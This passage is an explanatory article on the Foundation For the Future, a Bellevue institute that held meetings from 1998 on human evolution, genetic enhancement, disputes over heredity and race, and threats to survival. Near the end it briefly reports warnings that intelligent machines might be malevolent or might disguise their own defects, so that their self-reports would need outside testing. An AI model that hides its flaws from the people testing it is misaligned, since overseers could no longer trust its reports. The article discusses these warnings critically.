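# Foundation For the Future: its work on future intelligence and threats to human survival

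## What was the Foundation For the Future and how did its meetings work?

The Foundation For the Future was a privately endowed institute in Bellevue, Washington, that held meetings about the next thousand years of human life. Walter Kistler, an inventor of sensors, and Bob Citron, an aerospace entrepreneur, founded it in 1996. Starting in 1998, the foundation invited biologists, physicists, social scientists and futurists (people who study possible futures) to workshops, seminars and one large symposium, and published transcripts of the discussions. The guests discussed how human intelligence had evolved, whether genetic engineering or machines would change it, and whether humans would survive.

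### Founders, money and neutrality

Kistler was a Swiss physicist who joined Bell Aircraft in the United States in 1951. Quartz crystals produce a tiny electric charge when pressed, and Kistler had found a way to amplify that charge so that engineers could use it to measure force and acceleration. The University of Illinois' *In memoriam* (2018) for one of his colleagues recounts that he applied the method to rocket guidance at Bell. He later founded several instrument companies.

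Citron's career was more varied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robert A. Citron dies at 79; space visionary* (2012), he tracked the Soviet satellite Sputnik 1 within 48 hours of its launch in 1957 and later built tracking stations for the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory. He then ran a centre that used Teletype machines and more than 2,000 correspondents to alert scientists to earthquakes, fireballs and fish kills. He started an expedition business that is now part of the Earthwatch Institute, and in 1983 he developed Spacehab, a pressurised module for the space shuttle's cargo bay. He and Kistler founded the rocket company Kistler Aerospace three years before the foundation.

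Kistler endowed the foundation in perpetuity, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Walter P. Kistler Becomes Sole Donor to the Racist Pioneer Fund*, a 2008 article mainly about his gifts to a fund with a history of promoting eugenics. Citron told guests at the opening of a March 2005 workshop that the foundation never sought outside funding. He said that in a thousand years, 40 generations on, it would host another group around a table to discuss similar issues. His remarks appear in the workshop's proceedings, the Foundation For the Future's *The Evolution of the Human Brain* (2006). Neither his speech nor the Southern Poverty Law Center's article gives the size of the endowment.

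"The Foundation advocates no causes or positions," the foundation stated at the front of its 2006 proceedings, explaining that scholars and the public gain most when research and debate circulate freely. This policy covered what the foundation said in its own name but not its choice of guests or questions, through which a host can strongly influence a meeting. The standing questions for the workshops included what role dysgenics plays in the development of societies. Dysgenics is the disputed claim that a population's inherited abilities decline because people with less of them have more children, and the question's wording assumes that it plays some role.

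Citron told the Southern Poverty Law Center that Kistler had one vote on the board of trustees and that the board did not let his personal views influence the foundation. But Kistler's influence went beyond that vote, since he and Sesh Velamoor, the deputy director for programmes, chose the guests for the 2005 workshop.

### The programmes

In 1998 the foundation set up the Center for Human Evolution, which ran small workshops, funded studies and published results. The Humanity 3000 series began in April 1999 and dealt with what will decide humanity's survival and condition up to the year 3000. Its two seminars that year led up to a much larger symposium in August 2000.

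In March 1999, Robert Muller, a former assistant secretary-general of the United Nations who advised the foundation, described an ambitious plan for the symposium in a letter to Secretary-General Kofi Annan. Muller wrote that the "newly created" foundation would gather the world's 100 best futurologists and evolutionary scientists in Seattle, in time to issue a report for the UN's Millennium Assembly. Gillian Sorensen, the official who replied for Annan, thanked Muller for his book and did not mention the foundation. The UN archives hold their exchange (Sorensen and Muller, 1999). It is unknown whether any report reached the Assembly.

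The political scientist Sohail Inayatullah, who took part in the early Humanity 3000 meetings, recorded their themes. The evidence for the later years is fragmentary. The physicist Paul Davies contributed *Physics for the Third Millenium* (2004) to the fourth numbered seminar. *An Amazing Conference on Energy* (2007), by the futurist David Houle, describes a meeting he attended as an observer. *Future of Planet Earth* (2009), a notice from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), covers a seminar that the foundation ran with UNESCO.

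| Date | Meeting | Subject | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | Workshop 1 | Evolution of human intelligence | Foundation For the Future |
| February 1999 | Workshop 2 | Evolution of human intelligence | Foundation For the Future |
| 11–14 April 1999 | Humanity 3000 seminar | Space exploration, global ethics, human enhancement | Inayatullah |
| 26–29 September 1999 | Humanity 3000 seminar | Whether there is one science or many; population; technology against relations with other peoples and beings | Inayatullah |
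| November 1999 | Workshop 3 | How evolution works | Foundation For the Future |
| May 2000 | Workshop 4 | Cultural evolution | Foundation For the Future |
| August 2000 | Humanity 3000 symposium | Global ethics, science and technology, sustainability | Inayatullah |
| 21–23 August 2004 | Humanity 3000 seminar no. 4 | Included physics in the third millennium | Davies |
| 19–20 March 2005 | Workshop 5 | Evolution of the human brain | Foundation For the Future |
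| Spring 2007 | Energy conference | Energy over the next thousand years | Houle |
| 3–5 June 2008 | Seminar with UNESCO, Paris | Future of planet Earth | IUPAC |

This list is certainly incomplete. There was a fourth seminar, so there must have been a third, but neither Inayatullah nor Davies gives its date. There was also a Humanity 3000 "knowledge workshop" on the consequences of contact with extraterrestrial intelligence. In 2008 the Southern Poverty Law Center described several seminars a year as the foundation's main activity, so the gap between 2000 and 2004 is more likely due to missing records than to a lack of meetings. The dates of the symposium are also uncertain. Inayatullah gives them as "August 13-26th", which would make it two weeks long, but both seminars lasted four days, so 13–16 August seems more likely.

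By 2007 the foundation had moved somewhat away from its thousand-year brief. Fifteen energy experts and about as many observers met for three days to consider energy sources over this century, the next few centuries and the next millennium. According to Houle, the experts kept returning to the coming decades, and Citron said at the close that this was the foundation's first conference in ten years to keep coming back to the next hundred years. Inayatullah's account casts some doubt on Citron's remark, since he had already warned after the 1999 and 2000 meetings that talk of the far future tends to slip into current worries such as overpopulation and the environment.

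Besides holding meetings, the foundation offered research grants, commissioned a 15-minute film called *Cosmic Origins* and published its proceedings. Every year from 2000 to 2011, it also awarded the Kistler Prize, $100,000 and a gold medallion, for work on the connection between human heredity and human society. Critics objected to some of the winners. From 2003, the foundation also gave a $10,000 award for writing popular science books. The Humanity 3000 seminars contributed to a separate expert questionnaire, the Millennium 3000 study.

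### Who came

In 2006 the foundation listed eleven advisers and three advisers emeriti. The emeriti included the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson and the biochemist Christian de Duve. The eleven advisers included Muller, the physicist Michio Kaku, the anthropologist Donald Johanson, the neurobiologist William Calvin and the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. Another adviser, Barbara Marx Hubbard, led the Foundation for Conscious Evolution and hoped for a spiritual change in humanity as much as a technical one. Four of the five organisations that co-operated with the foundation were futurist bodies, such as the World Future Society, and the fifth was a science museum in Seattle.

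The circle was fairly tight. Calvin advised the foundation, spoke at the fifth workshop and won its book award in 2006.

The Humanity 3000 meetings drew a wider range of participants, including people who would seldom share a panel. Inayatullah said their politics ran from the extreme right to the new left. Robert Shapiro, who wrote on genetics and space, argued that science is universal and objective. The cultural critic Ziauddin Sardar replied that there are several valid ways of knowing the world, and that civilisations differ in more than the questions they ask within a single science. The seminar did not resolve the disagreement. Inayatullah thought the results of any single meeting mattered far less than the conversations the foundation would accumulate over centuries.

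### The workshop

The Center for Human Evolution held invitation-only workshops for six to ten scholars at the foundation's building in Bellevue. The fifth, in March 2005, shows the procedure in detail.

The foundation began with a short list of what it called critical questions. One was whether human brains would differ significantly in the future, given what technology might do to them. Kistler and Velamoor then picked eight scholars, among them the psychologists Steven Pinker and Endel Tulving and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Each wrote a paper and submitted an abstract in advance, which the staff sent to everyone attending.

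On the first morning, Citron introduced Kistler, explained the foundation and showed the film. Velamoor then set out the purpose of the meeting. Each scholar had about an hour to present a paper and take questions, and three officers of the foundation and four outside observers joined in. Round-table discussion was meant to draw the papers together, and the group finished with a long session on what new knowledge of the brain might mean for humanity. The participants did not have to reach a set conclusion.

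Afterwards a transcriber worked from the tapes, and the participants could review and amend what they had said. The book came out in April 2006, thirteen months after the meeting. Because speakers could make changes, these volumes are evidence of what each was content to see in print, which may differ from what they said in the room.

### The symposium and its vote

The August 2000 symposium worked differently because it was meant to reach a conclusion. The fullest description of its procedure comes from Anthony Judge, a participant who disliked it and set out his criticisms in *Dialogue Challenges towards the Year 3000* (2000), on the website Laetus in Praesens. Judge worked on a database of more than 40,000 world problems and some 35,000 strategies for dealing with them.

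Participants discussed a limited set of themes in groups, and each group put forward what it thought critical to human survival. Successive votes narrowed the resulting six issues to three, then two, then a single consensus view. Artists drew the discussion as it happened. Teachers and students sat in as observers, which Judge thought worked very well.

Judge objected with an analogy from the founders' own trade. A spacecraft has many control systems, and the crew must keep all of them ready because nobody knows in advance which one they will need in an emergency. He argued that outvoting a minority at a meeting is like removing one of those systems, and asked, "Who would design a space craft control system by vote?" He had in mind one issue that was voted out, the one most concerned with how to take diversity of views into account. Its label in the vote had not conveyed what its group meant.

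The image is based on Ashby's Law, a principle from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. The law states that a controller can keep a system steady only if its responses are at least as varied as the disturbances it must counter. If humanity faces many different threats, a plan with one priority will fail against most of them. Judge wanted organisers to use software and mathematical tools to map how the participants' concerns fitted together, including minority concerns.

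He conceded, though, that rooms and speaking time are limited, so organisers must pick out a few themes for discussion, and that adversarial debate is useful for setting immediate priorities. He also admitted that he was far from clear about what the symposium's problem of synthesis was, or what anyone could do about it.

With those concessions, his argument still counts against using the vote to find out what humanity needs in order to survive, because the vote measured what the guests found most pressing that week, and the hosts had picked the guests. Voting remains a fair way to decide what a hundred people should discuss after lunch. The spacecraft comparison also overstates the case for the losing themes. Engineers know that each system on a craft is necessary, but nobody had shown that about the six conference topics.

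Losing arguments can survive a vote if they are recorded. The foundation transcribed the formal sessions, and Judge praised it for that. But he added that some participants found the volumes hard to penetrate, and that the symposium had been unable to build on the proceedings of the two earlier seminars. A theme that lost the vote was therefore likely to be recorded but not used at the next meeting. The simplest fix would have been to publish all six issues ranked, with the votes for each. Neither Judge nor Inayatullah gives a tally or names the issue that won. Inayatullah's three themes of ethics, science and technology, and sustainability may be the three that survived the first cut, but he does not connect them with the voting.

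### The end of activity, and what can still be read

The foundation probably stopped its activities around 2011 or 2012, about fifteen years into a planned thousand years, but there is no dated announcement of its end. Its latest meeting with a firm date is the Paris seminar of June 2008. IUPAC noted in September 2009 that the seminar's 358 pages of proceedings were on the foundation's website. The foundation gave both its awards for the last time in 2011. Citron died on 31 January 2012 and Kistler in November 2015. It is not known what happened to the endowment.

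Some of the proceedings outlived the foundation because others kept copies. The volume on the human brain is on a server at the University of California, San Diego, where one of the eight speakers, Ajit Varki, worked. A library record for the Foundation for the Future's *Future of Planet Earth* links to a copy in UNESCO's digital library, and a private website carries the report on extraterrestrial contact. The survival of the other proceedings is less certain. In 2006 the foundation offered the proceedings of all five workshops as free downloads on its own site. The Internet Archive saved pages from that site in 2008 and 2012, but it may not have saved the books they link to.

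## What did it expect to happen to human intelligence?

Few people at the foundation's meetings expected natural evolution to change the human mind. At the March 2005 workshop, Terrence Deacon said that it would probably not alter the brain in the next thousand years unless a group was isolated for a very long time on Mars or somewhere similar. The guests talked mostly about changes that people might make themselves, through genetic engineering, drugs, brain implants, new ways of raising children or new cultures. They disagreed about which of these would work and about whether heredity explains differences in intelligence between groups. Kistler's private donations later drew attention to the dispute over heredity.

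### Genetic forecasts in 1999

The boldest forecasts came early. The geneticist Leroy Hood told the September 1999 seminar that humanity was in the middle of the grandest revolution in its history. According to Inayatullah, within a generation medicine would move from preventing genetic disease to enhancing people and then to recreating them. Parents would know their children's genetic makeup and could watch a child's future health unfold on a screen. Many could choose selective abortion. Intelligence would rise, and a new species might appear. Inayatullah does not separate Hood's forecast from his own, so the new species may be Inayatullah's addition. At the April seminar, a gene splicer who had left the United States, where some genetic research was illegal, said that somebody had probably cloned a human already.

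The generation Hood allowed for his forecast is nearly over. By 2025 American companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were selling tests that rank a couple's embryos by predicted intelligence. Parents use them to choose among embryos they already have, without editing any genes, so this falls well short of recreating people.

Germline engineering, which changes genes in eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change, would go further. Inayatullah quotes its best-known advocate, Gregory Stock of the University of California, Los Angeles, but from a book and a website, so Stock may not have attended the seminars. Stock thought that humans were about to take control of their own evolution, and that better computers would let them manage the genome's complexity. Inayatullah doubted this, writing that any attempt to engineer life has side effects. Computers do not remove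 that difficulty, because somebody would still have to test their predictions on children.

Meng Kin Lim, an aerospace physician from Singapore, wanted social equality to remain the most important principle in any attempt to raise intelligence.

### Pinker's doubts about designer babies

The Foundation For the Future set the 2005 workshop four questions:

1. How should scholars assess the brain's evolution in the past, the present and a future that might include germline engineering, technological augmentation, cultural indoctrination and space colonies?
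2. What does the brain's plasticity, its capacity to change with experience, imply for the debate over nature and nurture?
3. Will technology make future brains significantly different?
4. Will a global "brain protocol" emerge to regulate interference with the brain, and should it?

On the second day the scholars chose open discussion over a fixed list, and nobody returned to the protocol. They talked much more about whether anyone would be able to change the brain at all.

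Steven Pinker thought genetic enhancement of the mind highly unlikely within the lifetimes of those present. He began with failed forecasts. In 1932 Winston Churchill predicted that within fifty years people would grow chicken breasts and wings without the chicken, and in 1955 a vacuum-cleaner manufacturer expected nuclear-powered models within ten years. Pinker said futurists often count a technology's benefits and forget its drawbacks, while its users consider both.

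Pinker's main argument came from genetics. Studies of twins and adopted children show that genes strongly influence the mind, yet researchers had found few or no single genes with a consistent effect on it. They had not found one gene behind schizophrenia or autism. They were even less likely to find one for musical talent, because a single fault can break a complex system but will hardly ever give it a new ability. Most genes also have several effects. One type of receptor helps memory, and mice with extra receptors of that type learned a water maze faster but were more sensitive to pain. Pinker had read of a human gene that raises IQ by ten points on average and carries a 10 percent chance of a disorder that leaves people in a wheelchair with uncontrollable muscle spasms.

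He added that nobody could ethically run the experiments needed to do better, because a failure would be a deformed child. Parents badly want to help their children, but he thought they were even more afraid of harming them. They would have to go through in vitro fertilisation for a child who would probably be no different, though the child might be slightly more talented, or might be less talented or deformed.

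Pinker also argued that there was a ceiling on what enhancement could do. Identical twins who grow up together share their genes and their home, yet their traits often correlate at only about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. He concluded that even someone who could insert all 22,000 human genes could predict the result only about half as well as they might hope. This was a weak part of his case, because the correlation measures how well genes account for differences among existing people and doesn't limit how far a new combination of genes could raise the average. For IQ, the correlation between identical twins is also higher, usually above 0.8. His point about single genes has held up better, but embryo selection gets around it by adding up the tiny effects of thousands of variants, none of which would be worth inserting alone.

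The others mostly accepted that enhancement would be difficult. Deacon worried that a totalitarian government might impose what parents would refuse. Pinker answered that such a government would be so terrible, with or without the technology, that the technology was a red herring. Velamoor asked why a free market would not settle the matter, and Pinker expected informed parents to buy very little. Deacon objected that if even 0.001 percent of people altered their children's genes, those genes would enter the population and proliferate. He overstated this, since most rare variants die out by chance, though nobody could take back one that did spread.

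Ajit Varki, a physician and molecular biologist, made the same distinction. "Do what you like to yourself, but don't do it to the germline," he said. In the few trials where ordinary gene therapy had worked, some of the children were developing leukaemia. Those treatments changed only body cells, so the patients would not pass the damage on to their own children. The next day Varki put the dangers of genetic modification at the top of his list of issues.

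### Implants, drugs and direct access to computers

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby expected brain chips to overtake genetic enhancement. To redesign a child ethically, scientists would have to predict how each change affects every system in the developing brain, which he thought was 500 or 1,000 years away. A chip would instead go into a brain that has already developed. Tooby thought something like a direct feed from the internet was plausible in roughly a century, although a chip that improved every kind of thinking would be much harder to make.

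Pinker agreed that implants were simpler than genetic enhancement but doubted them too, because the brain pulses with every heartbeat, implants cause infection and scarring, and nobody understood the brain's code well enough to connect it to a chip. Healthy people already have eyes, a voice and ten fingers, so he thought a better Palm Pilot, a handheld computer of the time, would always beat a chip with "60 little prongs". He made an exception for paralysed or blind people, for whom even a crude connection would be better than none. Twenty years later, in 2025, implants for controlling a computer by thought were still in trials, mainly with paralysed people.

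Implants then dealt only with the senses and movement, but Deacon was sure they would go further. He said that once people could draw directly on computing power, the boundary of what counts as human nature would move, and he did not think anyone knew how to work out the consequences. Pinker's preference for the handheld computer does not really resolve the problem Deacon raised, because a person can come to depend on a machine without surgery. Deacon later noted that people already leave most of their practical knowledge to others, and asked how many in the room could repair a carburettor.

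Drugs received much less attention. Pinker expected drugs that would improve memory, attention or intelligence. He thought that the ethical problems were minor and that people would find a balance between the benefits and the drawbacks.

Apart from implants, machines came up on the second day only as children's gadgets and as robot carers in a thought experiment. Nobody asked what would happen if computers became more intelligent than people.

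### Childhood and culture

William Calvin expected more from education than from genes. He thought children born the same as today's could leave school substantially different. About 60 percent of the variation in general intelligence scores, he said, comes from tests that emphasise how many ideas a person can juggle at once and how quickly they can make good decisions. If scientists understood the mechanisms, they could train both abilities in early childhood, when the brain is easiest to shape. Calvin guessed that about 10 percent of educational practice rested on science. He hoped for closer to half, roughly the change he thought medicine had made in the twentieth century.

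He did not think they would need bigger brains. He suggested that a brain a third of the present size might work about as well if it kept the same organisation. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway objected that more than twenty scanning studies had linked brain size to scores on cognitive tests, with an overall correlation of about 0.3. That would mean brain size accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in scores.

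Calvin distinguished IQ from intelligence. This matters for his proposal because children who practise what a test measures may improve their scores without getting better at anything else. He also saw that groups with an agenda, such as religious groups, might develop the training machines. Pinker was more sceptical, and said that neuroscientists had "sold the country a bill of goods" by promising to reform education through a better understanding of neurons. He thought that children develop normally under most conditions short of extreme neglect, and that researchers should pay more attention to adolescence.

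Varki and Deacon thought that modern societies were already experimenting on their children. Deacon pointed out that young primates had been carried constantly for some 65 million years, until people began leaving babies in cradles and playpens. Varki worried about shorter breastfeeding, which he believed lowered IQ. He then asked the group whether 100,000 newborns raised on an island by robots, in perfect health but without contact with human culture, would have a language fifty years later. Tooby thought so, provided they still had affection and company. Pinker expected them to be significantly abnormal, because human brain development relies on a normal social environment. Varki considered the question open.

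Pinker noted that culture had already changed people a good deal, while their genes had presumably stayed the same. Violence had declined over centuries, and IQ scores were rising by about three points a decade. This rise, known as the Flynn effect, showed that measured intelligence could change within a few generations without genetic change. Some participants in the Humanity 3000 meetings hoped for much greater changes, for which there was less evidence. Inayatullah reports that the evolutionary theorist Ervin Laszlo wanted humanity to turn from conquest and control to co-operation and communication, including by extrasensory means. Barbara Marx Hubbard imagined travel, the internet and inner transformation producing a planetary consciousness. Joseph Coates, another of the foundation's advisers, found talk of psychic and spiritual consciousness ridiculous in any time frame.

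### Two objections to the discussion

On the second morning, Endel Tulving objected that the subject was supposed to be the future of the brain, but he could not find the brain anywhere on the list of issues. He argued that a changed brain matters only if it changes what people do, and that scientists did not know how knowledge becomes behaviour. People often know exactly what they should do and fail to do it. Tulving also objected to talk of "human nature" as if it were one thing, and asked what the others planned to do about the enormous differences between individuals.

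His first complaint applies to much of the discussion. Every route to higher intelligence depended on the assumption that more intelligent people would act more wisely, and Tulving had given a reason to doubt it. His second complaint was less fair to Pinker, who had already said that genes and families left up to half of the variation in intelligence and personality unexplained.

Richard Klein, an archaeologist, was more worried about whether humans would survive than about designer children. He listed climate change, bird flu and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and said there might be less than ten years to deal with them. Tooby replied that societies would not respond rationally to such threats until scientists understood how brains drive social behaviour. But governments had built sewers and run vaccination campaigns without that understanding, so they could hardly need Tooby's research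 before acting on the threats Klein listed.

Deacon was gloomy too. He said at the close that *Homo erectus* had survived for a million and a half years with simple tools and without destroying its environment, and he suspected that modern humans did not have long left. He hoped the foundation would serve as a time capsule.

### The dispute over heredity

The workshops regularly asked about dysgenics, and participants at the September 1999 seminar debated whether population and dysgenics were problems in themselves or symptoms of world inequality. According to Inayatullah, the majority, including the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Glayde Whitney and the author Michael Hart, regarded overpopulation and illegal immigration into rich countries as among humanity's biggest problems. He says that many participants, whom he does not name, believed that the poor were having too many children and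 the intelligent and wealthy too few, so that in the long run the stupid would rule the world and the human genome would be damaged. Inayatullah opposed these ideas, so his summary may be harsher than one their supporters would have written. It also leaves unclear how much of the genetic argument Jensen, Whitney and Hart each accepted.

Ziauddin Sardar and others answered that large families are a symptom of inequality and fear of the future. People who lack wealth, security and power have only other people as a resource. The Indian state of Kerala had low population growth, partly because it had strong social security and women controlled their own bodies and futures. Kerala is useful evidence about birth rates, but it does not settle the genetic claim. Supporting that claim would require evidence that parents of large families differ from others in genes that affect intelligence, not only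 in money or schooling.

Inayatullah argued that IQ tests measure the ability to take IQ tests, and that genes, culture, spiritual life and access to wealth together make up intelligence. He feared that the interest in racial and sexual differences was pushing science towards eugenics.

Dysgenics came up again briefly in 2005. Calvin observed that for about a century selective colleges had been bringing clever men and women together at the age when people choose partners. Tooby said that people with high IQs have fewer children, so if they increasingly married each other the population's average would fall. Pinker agreed, though he had just mentioned that IQ scores were rising. Better living conditions could in principle hide a genetic decline, but none of the three offered genetic evidence of one.

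Race caused more argument. According to the Foundation For the Future's transcript, Holloway described a study that compared the brains of Australian Aborigines and Germans. The Aboriginal brains were somewhat smaller overall, which stature and diet could explain, but their main visual area was about twice as large. Aborigines also did much better on tests of perception. Holloway said it took the researchers close to eight years to get the findings published. Varki was interested in the result but noticed that Holloway had started with "German" and finished with "Caucasian", extending a sample from one part of Europe to a whole race.

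Varki wanted scientists to abandon the word "race" and describe people's ancestry instead. One group of chimpanzees in West Africa has more genetic variation than all of humanity, he said, and the label "white" could cover both a Scandinavian and a fair-skinned immigrant from North India. Pinker considered this a call for euphemisms. He expected geneticists to find clusters of genes that matched ancestry and, at the scale of continents, roughly matched the traditional racial terms. He thought some of those genes might also affect intellect or personality. Any such differences would be trivial compared with what all people share, he thought, but he expected a public controversy.

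These positions are closer than they sounded, because a species with little variation can still have clusters. The clusters do not show that groups differ in intelligence, and Pinker did not claim that they do. Tooby argued that people's minds are likely to be built alike because sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents, and the brain's working parts must be fairly standard to fit together in the child. His argument makes fundamentally different kinds of human brain very unlikely but leaves room for small differences of degree.

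Anthony Judge objected to the measurement of intelligence itself. In his comments on the 2000 symposium, published on Laetus in Praesens, he argued that leaders need "integrative intelligence", which combines the insights of specialists and which a single scale does not capture. Members of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, are not renowned for managing complex situations, he wrote, and highly intelligent people had produced few credible solutions to the world's problems. He replied sharply to people who compare black and white IQ scores that, if whites did score higher, future generations might weigh this against the stupidity of slavery, colonialism, world wars and the nuclear arms race.

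Judge gives good reasons not to choose leaders by IQ. He does not show that IQ tests measure nothing useful, and his list of white people's stupidities is a poor argument against racial comparisons, because it treats a race as a single person. His practical suggestion was better: the foundation should study the evolution of collective as well as individual intelligence. Velamoor raised the idea of a "collective brain" in 2005, but Tulving said no such thing exists, only individual brains that behave differently in different company. Tooby disagreed, arguing that humans evolved in groups and that scientists can study how their minds work together.

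### The prizes and the founder's donations

The winners of the Kistler Prize held very different views.

| Year | Winner | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Edward O. Wilson | Evolutionary explanations of social behaviour |
| 2001 | Richard Dawkins | Explaining evolution from the gene's point of view |
| 2002 | Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza | Tracing human history through genes |
| 2003 | Arthur Jensen | Arguing that genes partly explain racial gaps in IQ |
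| 2004 | Vincent Sarich | Dating the split between humans and apes; defending race as a biological category |
| 2005 | Thomas J. Bouchard | Studies of twins who grew up apart |
| 2006 | Doreen Kimura | Sex differences in thinking |
| 2007 | Spencer Wells | Genetic studies of human migration |
| 2008 | Craig Venter | Sequencing the human genome |
| 2009 | Svante Pääbo | Recovering Neanderthal DNA |
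| 2010 | Leroy Hood | Automated DNA sequencing |
| 2011 | Charles Murray | Co-writing *The Bell Curve*, on intelligence and class |

Jensen, Sarich and Murray, who make up a quarter of the winners, are the ones most closely associated with the dispute over race. Another winner, Cavalli-Sforza, was a prominent critic of the idea of biological races. The foundation's book award also went to people with opposing views. Stock won in 2003 for *Redesigning Humans: Our Inevitable Genetic Future*, and Pinker, who told the workshop that no such future was inevitable, won in 2005.

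Kistler separately donated to the Pioneer Fund. In May 2008 Heidi Beirich reported for the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil-rights organisation, that he had become the fund's only donor and had given it $200,000 since 2003. Its founders set up the fund in 1937 to promote eugenics, and it has paid for research on heredity and racial differences and supported groups that oppose immigration. The SPLC classes it as a hate group.

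The psychologist J. Philippe Rushton ran the fund from 2002 until his death and received more than $1 million from it for his own work, according to the SPLC's *Pioneer Fund*. Rushton claimed that races differ in brain size and intelligence. The Stanford biologist Mark Feldman called one of Rushton's main books "laughable". Kistler admired Rushton's work, according to an SPLC photo caption. Kistler also defended the donations, saying he would happily give more and praising the fund for its courage, in a passage from Beirich's article quoted by the blogger Dave (2008).

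The British anti-racist group Hope not Hate has since reported that the fund, which many thought defunct, now operates as the Human Diversity Foundation.

The donations are evidence of Kistler's own views, not those of Hood, Varki or Pinker, and Beirich's report does not show that the foundation itself gave the fund any money. But Kistler was the foundation's benefactor, so his interests are relevant to why it kept returning to questions of heredity. He touched on the subject when he closed the 2005 workshop, though he did not mention race. He said the study of human beings had become taboo because people feel insulted when somebody classifies them or puts them in a group, and he hoped they would slowly rise above such feelings.

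## What did it say about machine intelligence and threats to human survival?

The foundation itself took no position on either subject. Guests at its Humanity 3000 meetings discussed intelligent machines more than scholars at the 2005 brain workshop did, but they mostly talked about the benefits and how people should treat such machines. Dangers came up more often in the Millennium 3000 study, a questionnaire that grew out of the meetings. Its panel thought controlling the forces that could destroy humanity was very important, and on average rated such control just below "reasonably plausible".

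### Machines at the Humanity 3000 meetings

According to Inayatullah, Michio Kaku predicted at the August 2000 symposium that artificial intelligence and genetics would make the future dramatically better for everybody. He expected new products, more wealth and a global culture and system of government. Ervin Laszlo was less interested in the technology than in the shift he hoped for from conquest to co-operation, which he called a move from "extensive" to "intensive" evolution.

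A society could do both, but each forecast omits a condition. Kaku's depends on the owners of the machines sharing the benefits, and Laszlo's depends on co-operation that includes everyone able to build a dangerous machine. Kaku also told his audience to "get on the train" of liberalism, science and technology or be left behind forever. Critics objected that this left no room for alternative futures.

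The futurist James Dator asked how long it would be before artificial intelligence made the decisions in court. He argued that ethics for new life forms could not come from historical experience, because nothing in the past would help with the problems they will create. The historian Howard Didsbury wanted to start with the dos and don'ts of the great religions. Dator was right that tradition provides little guidance on what people might owe a machine, but it is more useful for deciding what a machine may do to people. For example, convicting someone without a hearing is unjust even if a program runs the court.

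Yersu Kim, who had directed UNESCO's project on global ethics, wanted a worldwide ethical framework and more public scrutiny of science. Without them, he feared, "Saturday night laboratories" would create the future with no regulator watching. A few participants replied that global ethics would lead to a world government that took away individual freedoms. Others thought science was objective and ethics should come after it. Leaving ethics until later is risky with anything that can copy itself, because the people who release it may be unable to recall it.

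Inayatullah's essay includes a warning from outside the meetings. Doyne Farmer of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, wrote that humans' successors may be "cold and malevolent" if humans fail in the task of creating them, and far wiser than humans if they succeed.

In his comments on the symposium, published on Laetus in Praesens, Anthony Judge wrote that a higher intelligence might be skilled at disguising its own defects and blind spots, and might not know it had them. He was writing mainly about clever people, but he expected artificial intelligence to have similar trouble with problems that cross many fields. He did not predict that machines would lie, but if he was right, asking a machine about its weaknesses would not be enough, and somebody else would have to test it.

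The symposium closed with a debate about whether humanity would evolve successfully or end in global catastrophe. Inayatullah lists imperialism, racism, environmental problems and a crisis of governance as causes of catastrophe, but not machines.

### The Millennium 3000 questionnaire

Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon, who directed the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, ran the study in 1999 and 2000. The project's account of the study, *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012), contains the questionnaire, the scores and about ninety pages of comments, printed without names.

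The panel included participants in the Humanity 3000 seminar and people recommended by research institutes and the network's regional branches. Glenn and Gordon found others through internet searches and published work. Most of the average scores are consistent with 41 to 46 answers (4.302, for example, is 185 divided by 43), so around 45 people probably replied. The respondents were interested in the far future, so their averages cannot represent the opinion of scientists or the public.

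Panel members rated 19 factors on three scales.

| Score | Plausibility within 1,000 years | Importance if it happens | Power of policy or funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Absolutely certain | Overwhelming | Could change the outcome entirely |
| 4 | Almost certain | Very important | Major effect |
| 3 | Reasonably plausible | Important | Significant effect |
| 2 | Maybe | Modest | Minor effect |
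| 1 | Almost impossible | Relatively trivial | No effect |

Glenn and Gordon multiplied the three averages to get an index that could range from 1 to 125. For control over destructive forces, the index was 2.891 × 4.341 × 3.788 = 47.5. The last column below omits plausibility.

| Factor | Plausibility | Importance | Policy | Index | Importance × policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and their environment | 4.114 | 4.163 | 4.095 | 70.1 | 17.0 |
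| Human genetic engineering | 4.302 | 3.951 | 4.098 | 69.7 | 16.2 |
| Abundant safe energy | 3.753 | 4.250 | 4.341 | 69.2 | 18.4 |
| Nanotechnology | 4.311 | 3.814 | 3.930 | 64.6 | 15.0 |
| Better governance | 3.091 | 4.429 | 4.000 | 54.8 | 17.7 |
| Increasing intelligence | 3.667 | 4.024 | 3.548 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| Control over destructive forces | 2.891 | 4.341 | 3.788 | 47.5 | 16.4 |
| Conscious technology | 3.545 | 3.548 | 3.738 | 47.0 | 13.3 |
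| Space migration | 3.093 | 2.977 | 3.651 | 33.6 | 10.9 |

Control over destructive forces ranked second in importance, behind governance, but eighth in the index. It would have ranked fourth if the index had left out plausibility. Genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) ranked well above it because the panel was almost certain that both would happen.

The questionnaire asked about "control over the forces that have the ability to destroy Humanity", so the low plausibility score of 2.891 measures how likely the panel thought control was, not how likely it thought destruction was. Several comments were gloomy. One member expected technology to advance faster than people's ability to control it, and another wrote that "each danger will be replaced by a new one". But a third considered asteroids, nuclear war and new epidemics unlikely and thought people could partly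 control all of them by deflecting asteroids, limiting weapons and monitoring disease.

Others were unsure what the question meant. One asked which forces it covered, and another wondered whether humanity would count as destroyed if most people chose to be replaced by some superior form. The average therefore combines answers to somewhat different questions.

The index also treats this factor badly, because multiplying by plausibility moves control down the list when it is less likely to arrive by itself. Multiplying by plausibility makes sense for dangers, since a more plausible danger deserves more attention. But control is a remedy, and a remedy that is less likely to arrive by itself may need more money and effort.

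Glenn and Gordon asked whether major climate changes would occur (3.761) and whether people could avoid the effects of abrupt ones (2.844). They did not ask a comparable question about whether humanity would be destroyed, so their scores cannot be compared with later estimates of extinction risk.

### What the panel expected of intelligence

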